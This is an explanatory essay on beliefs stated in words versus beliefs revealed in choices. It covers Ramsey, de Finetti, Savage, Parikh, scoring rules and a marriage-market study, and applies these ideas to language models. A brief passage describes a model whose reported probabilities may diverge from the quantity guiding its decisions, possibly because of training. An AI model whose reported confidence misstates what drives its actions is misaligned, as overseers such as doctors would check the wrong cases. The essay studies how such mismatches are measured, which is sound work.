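# Beliefs shown in choices and beliefs stated in words, in people and in artificial agents

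## What does it mean for a belief to be shown in choices or put into words?

People judge what someone believes by what that person says and does. The two usually agree, so people rarely need to ask which is the better guide. Philosophers have discussed how words and actions are related since at least the 1920s, and economists and decision theorists have developed methods for measuring beliefs through choices. Computer scientists have recently taken up the subject too, because programs that can state a probability for almost anything now also make decisions.

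The logician Rohit Parikh (2008), in *Sentences, Belief and Logical Omniscience, or What Does Deduction Tell Us?*, complained that most formal models of belief do not try to say what it means for someone to believe something. In one of his examples, an agent who prefers to stay dry says that it is raining, then goes out and leaves the umbrella at home. The agent's words suggest a belief that it is raining, but the choice to leave the umbrella suggests the opposite. Parikh wanted an account that would fit animals, whose actions are usually our only clue to their beliefs, as well as people who express their beliefs in language. He ended up with a separate definition for each kind of evidence.

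A *stated belief* is what an agent says it believes when asked, either as a sentence it accepts or as a probability it reports. A *choice-revealed belief* is a belief that an observer attributes to an agent to explain its choices, given assumptions about what the agent wants. Because the observer infers this belief rather than hearing it from the agent, the observer can be mistaken about it even after recording every choice correctly.

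### Believers without words, and beliefs without deeds

It would be simpler to pick one kind of evidence and drop the other. Neither covers enough ground for that.

Some creatures without language have beliefs. In *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* (1990), the American philosopher and logician Ruth Barcan Marcus described a man called Jean and his dog Fido, lost in a desert and behaving as thirsty creatures do. Both hurry towards what looks like water but is a mirage. Since Fido acts just as Jean does, Marcus asked on what ground anyone could deny that the dog wants to drink and believes there is something drinkable ahead. Wilkinson (2013), in *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals*, quotes the scene and concludes from it that language is vital for attributing beliefs but not for having them. Infants who cannot yet talk can also have beliefs.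 The example also shows that behaviour can reveal a false belief, since there is no water.

Fido's running doesn't show exactly what he believes. He may believe that there is water ahead, or only that there is something wet. Marcus thought the answer depended partly on whether dogs can tell water from other liquids about as well as people can, which experiments could test. Until someone does, Wilkinson recommends saying "something drinkable" rather than "water", because the broader description is less likely to be wrong. Jean, unlike Fido, can correct a wrong guess about what he believes. A single choice is usually consistent with a range of beliefs. More choices narrow the range, and a few words from the believer often narrow it faster.

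The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had already suggested how to define such wordless beliefs in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), his half of a symposium with G. E. Moore. A chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar stops eating that sort. One can say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean merely that it avoids them because of those experiences. Ramsey tentatively used usefulness to explain why avoiding them amounts to that belief and not some other. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous; otherwise it is passing up food. In general, any actions that are useful if and only if some sentence *p* is true might count as a belief that *p*, and the belief is true when *p* is. Ramsey did not claim to have the exact analysis, which he expected to be very difficult.

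Ramsey then turned from the chicken to beliefs that people express in words or other symbols and consciously assert or deny, because he thought these the most proper subject for logical criticism. His usual example was the judgment that Caesar was murdered. Outside an exam, it is hard to name anything that a person who believes this does differently from a person who thinks Caesar died of natural causes. Ramsey recognized this difficulty. He wrote that no uniform action follows from believing a given sentence, and that the belief may lead to no action at all except in particular circumstances.

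A good deal of what people believe is like this. Wilkinson suggests that language may allow people to have beliefs about what is possible or necessary, the distant future, their own mistakes and commitments, and other beliefs. He adds that a person can believe the sentence "This poem has a synecdoche in it" is true without yet knowing what a synecdoche is. An observer would have very little evidence of that belief apart from what the person says.

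Inferring beliefs from words also takes a rule, which philosophers call the disquotational principle. Olsson (2015), in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, gives the version that Saul Kripke discussed in 1979, which holds that a normal English speaker who assents to a sentence believes what it states. The assent must be sincere and reflective, and the speaker must not be confused about the words. The rule can still give strange results. In Kripke's story, Pierre grows up in France, hears good things about a city called "Londres", and assents to the French sentence meaning that Londres is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from the people around him, and assents to "London is not pretty". He doesn't know that the two names refer to the same city. The rule, applied once in each language, implies that Pierre believes of the same city that it is pretty and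 that it is not, even though he has made no error in logic and told no lie.

Marcus had a more general worry that the sentences people assent to, even sincerely, are often poor indicators of what they believe. She had in mind self-deception more than deceit. Philosophers disagree about how far to accept her view when words and deeds conflict. Here it is enough that a sincere statement is evidence of a belief, though it can mislead.

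### Why a choice needs a preference to go with it

Ramsey's definition is incomplete because whether an action is "useful" depends on what the agent wants. Avoiding poisonous caterpillars is useful to a chicken that would rather not be ill. Without that preference, the behaviour no longer points to any belief about poison, since the chicken might just dislike the caterpillars' colour.

Parikh's umbrella example also depends on the agent's preference for staying dry. Someone who enjoys getting wet can firmly believe it is raining and still leave the umbrella in the hall. According to Marcus, theorists of belief agree that beliefs help to explain an action along with desires, needs, wants and the particular circumstances. An observer who sees only the action therefore has one piece of evidence about at least two unknowns, the agent's belief and the agent's desire.

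A *degree of belief* is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an agent thinks something is. An agent with a degree of belief of 0.3 in rain thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain. A *utility* is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, such as arriving dry but having to carry an umbrella. Two people who both put the chance of rain at 0.3 may well make different choices about taking an umbrella because one is wearing a wool suit and the other is on the way to swim. People can also make the same choice with quite different degrees of belief. Decision theory accounts for this by weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability, and it uses carefully arranged bets to separate degrees of belief from utilities.

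*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial medical assistant that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The assistant may be overconfident about the diagnosis, in which case the fault lies in its beliefs. Or it may treat each further question as a burden on the patient, in which case the fault, if there is one, lies in its preferences. The behaviour is the same either way, but the remedy differs. A developer who knew the assistant's degree of belief could tell whether to correct its beliefs or its preferences.

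An observer who is free to attribute any preferences at all can explain away every choice, for example by saying that the agent with the umbrella wanted to be dry on Monday and wet on Tuesday. For choices to count as evidence of belief, the observer has to hold the preferences reasonably fixed from one situation to the next. This can be difficult because people's choices are sometimes inconsistent. Olsson quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson on an experiment in which subjects chose between the same pairs of options in session after session, without being able to remember their earlier answers. At first some subjects chose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and then *c* over *a*, which no fixed ranking can produce. The inconsistencies faded, and after six sessions all the subjects were almost perfectly consistent. Davidson took this to mean that the subjects had held consistent values from the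 start. If he was right, the choices in the first session did reflect those values, but with a good deal of noise.

A *mismatch* is a statement and a choice that no single belief could produce, given the preferences attributed to the agent. In the umbrella case, suppose that the agent wants to stay dry, that the umbrella is at hand and works, and that carrying it is no trouble. An agent who believed it was raining would take the umbrella, and an honest agent who didn't believe it would not say that it was raining. So no single belief about the weather explains both the statement and the choice. This conclusion depends on the assumptions about the agent. If the agent was lying, forgot the umbrella, or cares less about getting wet than the observer supposed, a single belief may explain both.

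Researchers usually study beliefs through *elicitation*, meaning any procedure for getting an agent to reveal a belief, such as a question, a bet or a decision task. Yamin and colleagues, in a review of work on human subjects, point out that nobody can observe a belief directly to check the result, and that the procedure may itself shape the belief. Asking people for a forecast can also change what they do later.

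### A speaker that has only begun to act

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, selects one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The text that a user supplies, whether a question or a page of instructions, is the *prompt*. The *context window* is the stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time, which normally includes the prompt, the earlier conversation and whatever the model has itself produced so far. A *tool-using agent* is a language model connected to other software, so that some of what it writes takes effect as a command: to search a database, run a piece of code or order a laboratory test. The result comes back into the context window as more text, and the model continues from there. ("Agent"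 on its own has the wider meaning it has in decision theory, of anything that chooses.)

If a language model had beliefs, it is not obvious what would hold them, because the model's output depends on its context window. One candidate is the *instance*, which Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, describe as the base model together with a particular text in its context window. Two instances of the same model can start from different text and give different answers to the same question. Researchers can therefore keep a model's first answer from influencing its second, which they cannot do with a human subject. Yamin and colleagues do this by asking for a model's probability in one context window and its decision in another.

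People disagree about whether models have beliefs at all. The two definitions allow a comparison before that is settled, because a model produces statements and selects actions, and an observer can ask whether a single degree of belief would account for both.

A dog shows its beliefs in what it does and cannot put them into words. A language model is almost the exact reverse. It can produce sentences about Caesar or the distant future, complete with probabilities, but until recently hardly any of its output did anything except appear on a screen for a person to read. Its choices are also harder to interpret because its preferences are less clear. We can safely assume that a dog in a desert wants to drink, and experimenters who study people can usually assume that they prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues observe that any specific assumption about a language model's utility is hard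 to justify, and that it is difficult to offer the model anything that would credibly count as a reward.

This matters to anyone who relies on a model's report of its own confidence. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 5 per cent. The usual check is calibration, which tests whether about one in twenty of all the patients given that figure have the disease. Calibration compares the model's statements with outcomes, so a model could pass the check while basing its decisions on some other quantity. It could also fail while acting on exactly the probability it reports, if that probability is wrong. Training might cause reports and decisions to differ, since Yamin and colleagues note that it may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities.

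Suppose the same model also decides which patients to test. Ordering a test for the patient it put at 5 per cent may be reasonable if the test is cheap and the disease is serious. But if it regularly tests patients it has put at 5 per cent and doesn't test otherwise similar patients it has put at 20 per cent, it is hard to find steady preferences that would explain these decisions given the reported numbers. A doctor who uses those numbers to choose which of the model's decisions to double-check will check the wrong patients.

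## How does decision theory work out beliefs from choices?

Suppose that an agent loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella, 5 by getting wet, and none by staying dry with empty hands. If her degree of belief in rain is *p*, her expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 5 × *p*. If she takes it, she loses 1 whatever the weather. So she does better to take it when 5 × *p* is more than 1, or when *p* is more than 0.2.

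An observer who knows these costs and sees her take the umbrella learns that she puts the chance of rain at 0.2 or more. If the only umbrella available costs 2 to carry, the threshold rises to 0.4, and if she leaves it behind, she puts the chance at 0.4 or less. If she leaves that one but would take one that costs 1.5, where the threshold is 0.3, her degree of belief lies between 0.3 and 0.4. The observer gets an exact number only by finding an umbrella that she would just as soon take as leave.

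These inferences depend on knowing how bad each outcome is for her. If getting wet is really a loss of 10, each of those thresholds should be half as high. Since the 1920s, decision theorists have worked on making the inference exact, and on using the choices themselves, rather than the observer's guess, to work out how bad each outcome is.

### Prices for bets

Bets are useful for measuring belief because amounts of money are easy to adjust. In *La prévision*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937) measured a person's degree of belief by the price she considers fair for a bet. For example, a ticket might pay $10 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If she would buy it for anything under $3 and sell it for anything over $3, her degree of belief in rain is 0.3, because the ticket is worth $3 on average only if the probability of rain is 0.3.

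Baccelli (2015) points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that de Finetti's method works for people who are neutral about risk, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payout, but many people don't. Suppose someone's utility for a sum of money is its square root, and she thinks the probability of rain is 0.5. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains has an expected utility of 5 (half of 10), the same as $25 in hand. An observer who assumed she was neutral about risk would conclude that her degree of belief in rain was 0.25. A matching ticket on dry weather would also give 0.25, but the two degrees of belief should add up to 1.

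An agent's prices can also be inconsistent when it has no such dislike of risk. In an example of Parikh's, an agent named Carol assigns 0.3 to X, 0.3 to Y and 0.8 to "X or Y". These can't be probabilities, since the probability of "X or Y" is never more than the sum of the probabilities of X and Y. A bookmaker could exploit her with $10 tickets by selling her one on "X or Y" for $8 and buying from her one on X and one on Y for $3 each. Carol thinks all three prices are fair, but she has paid out $2 more than she has taken in.

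| What happens | Carol collects | Carol pays | Her total result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither X nor Y | $0 | $0 | –$2 |
| Exactly one of them | $10 | $10 | –$2 |
| Both X and Y | $10 | $20 | –$12 |

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey (1931) argued that a Dutch book can be made against anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. No Dutch book can be made against someone whose betting prices obey those laws.

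Carol's choices are *incoherent*, because no single set of probabilities makes all three prices fair. She can still make them by buying one ticket and selling two, and the bookmaker can keep her money. By contrast, nobody can face a choice between "$100 and it rained yesterday" and "$50 and yesterday was dry", because nobody can offer yesterday's weather as part of a prize. A person may still prefer one to the other, and some attempts to repair the betting method rely on such preferences.

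### Measuring beliefs and wants together

Ramsey's essay gives a procedure for an observer who starts out knowing neither the agent's beliefs nor her utilities. The observer needs an *ethically neutral* proposition, Ramsey's term for one whose truth makes no difference to her in itself. That a certain coin will land heads is usually a good candidate. The observer also needs two outcomes that she values differently, say a week in Rome and a week at home. He offers her "Rome if heads, home if tails" or "home if heads, Rome if tails". If she preferred Rome and thought heads more likely, she would choose the first gamble. So if she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, her degree of belief in heads is 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* define a degree of belief of 0.5 this way.

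Once the observer knows that the agent gives heads a probability of 0.5, he can measure her utilities. Suppose she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". Since she considers heads and tails equally likely, the utilities of A and D must add up to the same total as those of B and C, so A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. By finding more such pairs, he can build a scale with equal steps. Its zero and the size of its unit are arbitrary, as they are for a thermometer.

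Then he can measure her belief in anything else. Say that her scale puts staying dry with empty hands at 0, staying dry with the umbrella at –1 and getting wet at –5. If she is indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it, –1 must equal –5 × *p*, which makes *p* 0.2. In general, if she is indifferent between a sure outcome and a gamble on some proposition, her degree of belief in the proposition is

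(utility of the sure outcome – utility if false) ÷ (utility if true – utility if false).

This is the umbrella calculation run backwards, except that the observer has now measured the costs instead of assuming them.

Ramsey also sketched axioms, which are conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for the procedure to work. A *representation theorem* shows that preferences meeting such conditions always fit some probabilities and utilities. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott describes Ramsey's version as somewhat incomplete and proves a new theorem that does not need ethically neutral propositions.

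The American statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known of these theorems in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He divided a decision into *states*, the ways the world might turn out, and *consequences*, the things that might happen to the agent. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, assigns "wet" to rain and "dry" to no rain. Savage imagined an agent with preferences over all possible acts and placed several conditions on those preferences.

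For decision theory to work out a person's beliefs from her choices, she must be able to rank any two acts, and her rankings must not be circular. Where two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state must not affect her choice between them. If she prefers $10 to $5, she must still prefer it supposing that it rains, or that any other event occurs that matters to her choices. If she would rather bet on rain than on a home win in the football for a prize of $10, she must have the same preference whatever the size of the prize. She must prefer at least one consequence to another. There must also be enough states to divide events as finely as the measurement requires, which in Savage's system means infinitely many.

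An agent who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if the home team wins thinks rain more likely. With enough comparisons like this, an observer can rank all events by how likely she thinks they are. To turn the ranking into numbers, he compares her bets on rain with her bets on tosses of a coin that she treats as fair. If she would rather bet on rain than on two heads in a row, but would rather bet on a single head than on rain, her degree of belief in rain is between 0.25 and 0.5. Longer runs of tosses narrow this range. Once the observer has her probabilities, he can work out her utilities from the gambles she accepts.

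Savage showed that any agent who meets his conditions prefers act *f* to act *g* exactly when

π(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + π(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + … is greater than π(s₁)·u(g(s₁)) + π(s₂)·u(g(s₂)) + …

where π is a probability for each state and u is a utility for each consequence. (With infinitely many states an integral replaces the sum.) He also claimed that the choices leave room for only one π. The utilities are fixed too, apart from the zero and the unit. That would settle what she believes.

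### The same choices from different beliefs

The claim that there is only one π holds only if a given consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose Ann and Beth are betting on tomorrow's weather. Ann thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a dollar is worth the same to her either way. Beth gives rain a probability of 0.8 and dry weather 0.2, but a dollar is worth four times as much to her on a dry day, because she will have a picnic to pay for. If a bet pays *a* dollars in rain and *b* dollars in dry weather, Ann values it at 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*. Beth values it at 0.8 × 1 × *a* plus 0.2 × 4 × *b*, which is 0.8*a* + 0.8*b*. Both prefer whichever bet has the larger total of *a* and *b*, so they always make the same choice even though Beth thinks rain is more likely than Ann does.

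The general method, which Baccelli takes from the economist Edi Karni, is to multiply each state's probability by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. This leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Theorists have known of this difficulty for decades. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an observer with a complete record of the agent's preferences over acts could still fit any belief to that record by choosing suitable utilities.

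Baccelli's main example goes back to letters between Savage and the mathematician Robert Aumann. Mr. Smith, a surgeon, has a wife who needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and she wants to know what he really thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets on the result. Even if he thinks success and failure equally likely, his bets will also depend on how much money would mean to him as a widower.

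If he would become more cautious without her, so that the utility of money after her death is the square root of the amount, his bets are inconsistent. If he gives her death a probability of 0.5 and gives 0.1 to some event that can happen only if she survives, he would rather bet on that event for a prize of $100, but on her death for a prize of $9. If he would instead become an ascetic and prefer having less money, his bets would make it seem that he thinks her death is less likely than something impossible. In both cases he violates one of Savage's conditions, so the decision theorist can at least tell that something is wrong.

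He may also be so devastated that no amount of money would matter to him after her death. Then he will never bet on her death, and Savage's method gives it a probability of zero. Or he may be only sad enough to enjoy each dollar half as much. He then weighs bets on success against bets on failure as 0.5 to 0.25, so the decision theorist concludes that he puts the chance of success at two in three. Both husbands meet all of Savage's conditions, so their bets don't reveal the error. Mrs. Smith could go into the operation believing that her husband thought it safe, when he thought her chances were even.

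According to Baccelli, an observer can safely conclude very little from such bets. If the prizes on an event affect the agent's choices, the observer can conclude that she gives that event some probability above zero, but not that she thinks one event more likely than another.

The most popular way to avoid the problem comes from Frank Anscombe and Aumann's *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963). In their setup, the agent bets on something with unknown odds, such as a horse race, and the prizes are tickets in lotteries with known odds. An observer can then compare her attitude to money after each possible result. Anscombe and Aumann assume that she ranks the lotteries the same way whichever horse wins. The cautious Mr. Smith violates this assumption. If his wife lives, he will swap a sure $50 for a 50 per cent chance of $100, but if she dies, he will want a chance of about 71 per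 cent.

The downhearted Mr. Smith passes this test, however, because halving every utility doesn't change how he ranks lotteries. Beth passes it too. To rule them out, the theorist has to assume that the utilities themselves are the same in every state, which no choice between acts can confirm. As *Identification of misreported beliefs* notes, Savage's method and Anscombe and Aumann's both identify beliefs only if the theorist adds this assumption.

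Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-dependent utilities*, show that the assumption may not have a single meaning, because it depends on which outcome the observer treats as constant. Suppose a foreign crown will be worth $1 if a trade deal fails and $4 if it passes, and a trader who values dollars equally either way gives each result a probability of 0.5. An observer who treats a dollar as the constant prize will infer a probability of 0.5 from her bets. One who treats a crown as the constant prize will find that she values a crown paid if the deal passes four times as much as a crown paid if it fails, and will infer that she gives the deal a 0.8 chance of passing. Each probability is unique only given the observer's choice of constant prize.

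Savage replied to the Smith case by describing the consequences more fully. Mr. Smith wins "$50 and the operation has failed" rather than just "$50", and he can value this outcome as little as he likes without breaking any rule. Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem requires preferences over every act that one can form from the consequences. One of these acts would give Mr. Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in all states, including those in which it fails. He also objects that the new description leaves no way to express that some people's utilities depend on the state, as economists who study insurance assume.

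Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking Mr. Smith to rank hypothetical lotteries whose probabilities the experimenter states. One might give an even chance of "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$100 and the operation has failed". Because the experimenter sets the probabilities, Mr. Smith's own opinion of the operation doesn't affect his answers, which show only how he values money in each case. The downhearted Mr. Smith will be indifferent between adding $10 to the success prize and adding $20 to the failure prize, so a dollar after failure is worth half as much to him as a dollar after success. His ordinary bets make it look as if he thinks success twice as likely as failure, but once the decision theorist corrects for the value of money, they show that he thinks the two equally likely. For the devastated husband, the lotteries show that he ignores bets on his wife's death because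 he wouldn't care about the money, not because he thinks her death impossible, but they cannot show how probable he thinks it is.

Ranking these lotteries means, for example, preferring "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed". Mr. Smith surely has this preference, but nobody can offer him the choice. Baccelli concludes that when the agent has no influence over the event, no complete solution can be based on choices alone. If he is right, an observer who wants to work out beliefs from behaviour in such cases must also ask the agent what he would prefer and trust his answer.

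A bet can also be a poor guide to an agent's beliefs when the agent can influence the outcome. Baccelli borrows the example of an archer who can win $100 by missing the target. The archer may accept the bet even if he is perfectly confident of his aim, since he can miss on purpose.

### Paying for honest reports

Offering someone dozens of bets takes time. If the observer knows how she values the payment, he can instead ask for a probability and pay her according to a *scoring rule*, a formula that depends on her report and what happens. Under the quadratic rule, the usual example, reporting a probability *r* of rain earns her 1 – (1 – *r*)² points if it rains and 1 – *r*² points if it doesn't.

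Suppose she believes the probability of rain is 0.3. If she reports 0.3, she gets 0.51 points if it rains and 0.91 if it stays dry, so her expected score is 0.79. Reporting 0.5 gives her 0.75 in any weather, and reporting 0 gives her an expected score of 0.70. Whatever her true degree of belief *p*, reporting *r* instead of *p* lowers her expected score by (*r* – *p*)², so she does best to report *p*. Her report is a stated belief, but it is also a choice of one bet from many.

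The argument assumes that her utility rises linearly with her points. A risk-averse person will move her report towards 0.5, because a report of 0.5 earns the same points whether or not it rains. One remedy is to use the points as chances of winning a single fixed prize. Someone who maximizes expected utility and cares only about that prize wants the highest chance of winning it, so risk aversion gives her no reason to change her report. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, tested this experimentally with the quadratic rule and found evidence that the remedy made people treat points as a risk-neutral person would.

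Karni proposed methods in 2009 that require even less. The agent states a probability for rain, and a computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is lower than her report, she wins a prize if it rains. If it is higher, she wins the same prize with a chance equal to the number. An honest report ensures that she gets whichever of these two bets she thinks she is more likely to win. She needn't be neutral about risk or maximize expected utility, but she does need to see why honesty is her best strategy. In another version, the chance of winning rises like the price at an auction, and she decides when to drop out. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* found in experiments that this "clock" version measures beliefs more accurately when enough of the participants are naive, partly because more of them find the best strategy.

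Neither remedy helps with Mr. Smith. If he is paid by the quadratic rule, the downhearted husband does best to report a two-in-three chance of success, and the devastated one does best to report certainty. *Identification of misreported beliefs* notes that almost all such mechanisms have this problem when utilities vary with the state. A researcher studying a language model has even less information to work with, which is one reason some recent tests assume no particular utility function.

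### Varying what the chooser knows

In *Revealed Beliefs and the Marriage Market Return to Education*, Andrew and Adams (2025) studied whether parents in Rajasthan, in northern India, keep their daughters in school because they expect it to bring a better marriage. They surveyed 4,582 caregivers of adolescent girls. Nearly four in five of the caregivers had never attended school, and asking them for probabilities did not look promising, so Andrew and Adams asked them to make choices for imaginary girls instead.

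Andrew and Adams randomly assigned parents to one of two kinds of question about a daughter's marriage. The first kind gave all the facts, as in a choice between an early marriage to a less desirable groom and a later marriage to a better one, so the answers show only what parents want. The second kind described a single offer and asked whether to accept it or wait, without saying what offers would come later, so the answers also depend on what parents expect. Andrew and Adams then looked for the beliefs that would reconcile the two sets of answers.

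In a simplified case, suppose parents' answers to the first kind of question give a good match next year a utility of 10 and a poor one a utility of 0. If parents accept an offer with a utility of 4 this year about half the time, they must value waiting at about 4 too, so they think the probability of a good offer next year is about 0.4. This applies Ramsey's formula to a marriage offer instead of an umbrella. Real answers vary from parent to parent, so Andrew and Adams estimate the probability from how often parents accept good offers and how often they accept poor ones. Each parent answered too few questions to estimate individual beliefs, so the method gives average beliefs across a group.

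One study found that parents dislike college education for a girl if it does not affect whom she marries, but believe that it greatly improves her chance of marrying a desirable groom. In a simulation without this expected benefit, the number of girls still in school at 16 fell by 60 per cent.

Five years later, Andrew and Adams checked what the families had done. They found that 25 per cent of the daughters had still been in school at 18, while the model had predicted 23 per cent. The model slightly overpredicted marriages after that age, which Andrew and Adams think may be due to the pandemic or to changing norms. Predicting real decisions successfully is good evidence that the survey answers reflected how the families make choices. It is weaker evidence about the beliefs on their own, since a mistaken belief combined with a mistaken preference could have given the same prediction. Andrew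 and Adams say that parents need not have definite beliefs already formed. Parents may have learned which choices tend to turn out well, and act as if they had worked out the odds.

### Do the numbers describe anything in the agent?

That remark leads to a more basic objection to representation theorems. The theorems show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, an observer can describe her as having certain degrees of belief, but they do not show that she actually has them.

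The philosopher Lyle Zynda developed this point in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). If an agent fits Savage's description perfectly, we can multiply each of her probabilities by nine and add one. Her "beliefs" now run from 1 to 10 and no longer obey the laws of probability, but with a suitably altered rule for combining them with her utilities, they account for exactly the same choices. She takes the umbrella when her belief in rain exceeds 2.8 instead of 0.2. Her choices alone therefore can't show that she has probabilities in her head rather than these other numbers.

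One reply is that the two descriptions differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. I find this reasonable as far as it goes, since Zynda's agent ranks events from least to most likely in the same order under either description. Another reply is that we should prefer the ordinary description because it is simpler, but it is not clear why the simpler description should be the psychologically true one.

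 It is no help with Ann and Beth, whose bets are identical although they disagree about whether rain is likelier than not.

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), add that real people break the axioms, so the theorems strictly don't apply to them. A theorist can respond by attributing to a person whatever beliefs fit most of their choices and treating the other choices as noise, much as Andrew and Adams do. But then the result depends partly on how the theorist measures fit. A theorist can also define degrees of belief as the numbers that a theorem produces. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this leaves open whether those numbers have anything to do with the confidence that explains what people do.

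Ramsey himself seems to have had second thoughts. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short postscript he wrote to his essay in 1929, he stopped treating the laws of probability as part of a psychological theory and treated them instead as a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility. On that reading, Carol's prices show that this theory cannot describe her consistently, but not what is going on in her mind.

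Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), attack the link between belief and preference itself. They imagine a Buddhist monk who is indifferent to everything that might happen. He can still be confident about some things and doubtful about others, but he has no preferences from which an observer could infer those beliefs. Savage excludes him by requiring at least one strict preference, and Baccelli agrees that total indifference is compatible with any beliefs. The devastated Mr. Smith is similarly indifferent to everything that follows his wife's death.

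A defender of the betting method can say that the monk's beliefs consist in what he *would* choose if he cared about the prizes. But a monk who had come to care about money might have changed his mind about other things as well. It seems better to treat bets as a way of measuring beliefs, as a thermometer measures heat, and not as a definition of them. The monk would then have beliefs that bets can't measure, and an observer would have to ask him what they are.

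## What are e-belief and i-belief in Parikh's account?

Savage's method works only on someone who can rank any two acts and whose rankings never form a circle, and few people are that consistent. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (2007), a draft of the paper he published the next year, Parikh kept the rough idea that people choose according to their beliefs and preferences, but dropped the exact numbers. In his account, an agent either believes a sentence or doesn't, and an observer works out which from the agent's plans.

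### Believing everything that follows

Parikh was arguing mainly with logicians, who usually describe beliefs in terms of *possible worlds*, or complete ways things might be. In their model, a person believes a sentence if it is true in every world she has not ruled out. Suppose Maria believes that today is Tuesday and that the library is open on Tuesdays. She has ruled out every world where either belief is false, and the library is open today in all the worlds that remain. The model therefore implies that she believes the library is open today, even if she has never put the two beliefs together.

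The same goes for consequences that would take a lifetime to work out. Everyone in the model is *logically omniscient*, meaning that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs, including every truth of logic. Anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic therefore also knows all the theorems. *Belief and Incompleteness* shows how odd this is with an imaginary conversation between two artificial agents. One of them knows the rules of chess, which settle whether White can force a win, so the agents conclude that it must already know whether White can, and that there is no reason to play. But no foreseeable computer could search enough of the game to find out.

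Real people miss much easier consequences. Parikh takes an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. Most people are tempted to say 10 cents. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students answered wrong, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan.

Failing to see some consequences of one's beliefs can even be useful. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a logically omniscient person with two contradictory beliefs would believe every sentence. Parikh imagines someone who accepts that all men are equal and knows that Gandhi and Hitler were both men, but denies that the two were equal. It follows logically from her beliefs that pigs fly, but she is unlikely to conclude that.

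Logicians have tried to repair the model, for instance by adding that a person must be aware of a sentence to believe it. Parikh replies with Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians were plainly aware of it, yet nobody had proved or refuted it when he wrote. Another repair limits people to what they could compute in a reasonable time. But theories of computing time measure how quickly the work grows over an infinite family of questions. By that measure any single yes-or-no question is easy, because either a short program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

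Parikh thinks these repairs skip a step, because before choosing a logic of belief, a theorist should say how anyone could find out what a person believes. In *Logical Omniscience in the Many Agent Case* (2007), he explains knowledge in terms of strategies in games, and calls this the same trick that Ramsey used to derive probabilities from choices.

### Belief states and what changes them

Parikh's model begins with a set of *belief states*. He leaves open what they consist of, and does not assume that they are sentences in the agent's head. A *choice situation* is a set of options, such as taking an umbrella and leaving it. The agent's belief state and preferences lead her to pick one of the options:

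belief state × preferences × choice situation → belief state × choice

A belief state appears on both sides because her beliefs may change as she chooses.

An agent's beliefs can change in three other ways. She may observe an event, such as raindrops falling on her head. She may hear a sentence, such as "It is raining" (a dog's belief state may also change when it hears "Sit!"). Or she may make a deduction, which requires no new information from outside. For example, Jane thinks the weather is clear and is about to leave the building without an umbrella when she remembers that Jack came in with a wet one. Perhaps she was on the phone when she saw him and drew no conclusion. Now she concludes that it is raining, so she will no longer choose to leave without an umbrella.

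Since a deduction happens to an agent at a particular time, she can have a belief without yet having its consequences. This also lets Parikh answer a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. Socrates asks a slave boy for the side of a square with twice the area of a 2-by-2 square. The boy guesses 4, which gives an area of 16, and then 3, which gives 9. Finally he agrees that the diagonal of the small square is the right length. Socrates concludes that the boy had the answer in him all along, but then it is hard to see why he had to be led to it. In Parikh's model the boy's belief state changed, and such changes can affect what people do, as when carpenters use similar deductions to build furniture that doesn't collapse.

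A person can be logically omniscient about a small enough subject. Jill believes that pandas live in Washington, and that Quine was born in Ohio if and only if people at Harvard call rabbits "gavagai". Each of the three claims could be true or false, which gives eight combinations. Her beliefs leave two, in which either all three claims are true or only the one about pandas is. She can test any sentence built from these claims against both combinations, though she has to do the calculation each time. She believes the sentence if it is true in both, disbelieves it if it is false in both, and otherwise suspends judgment.

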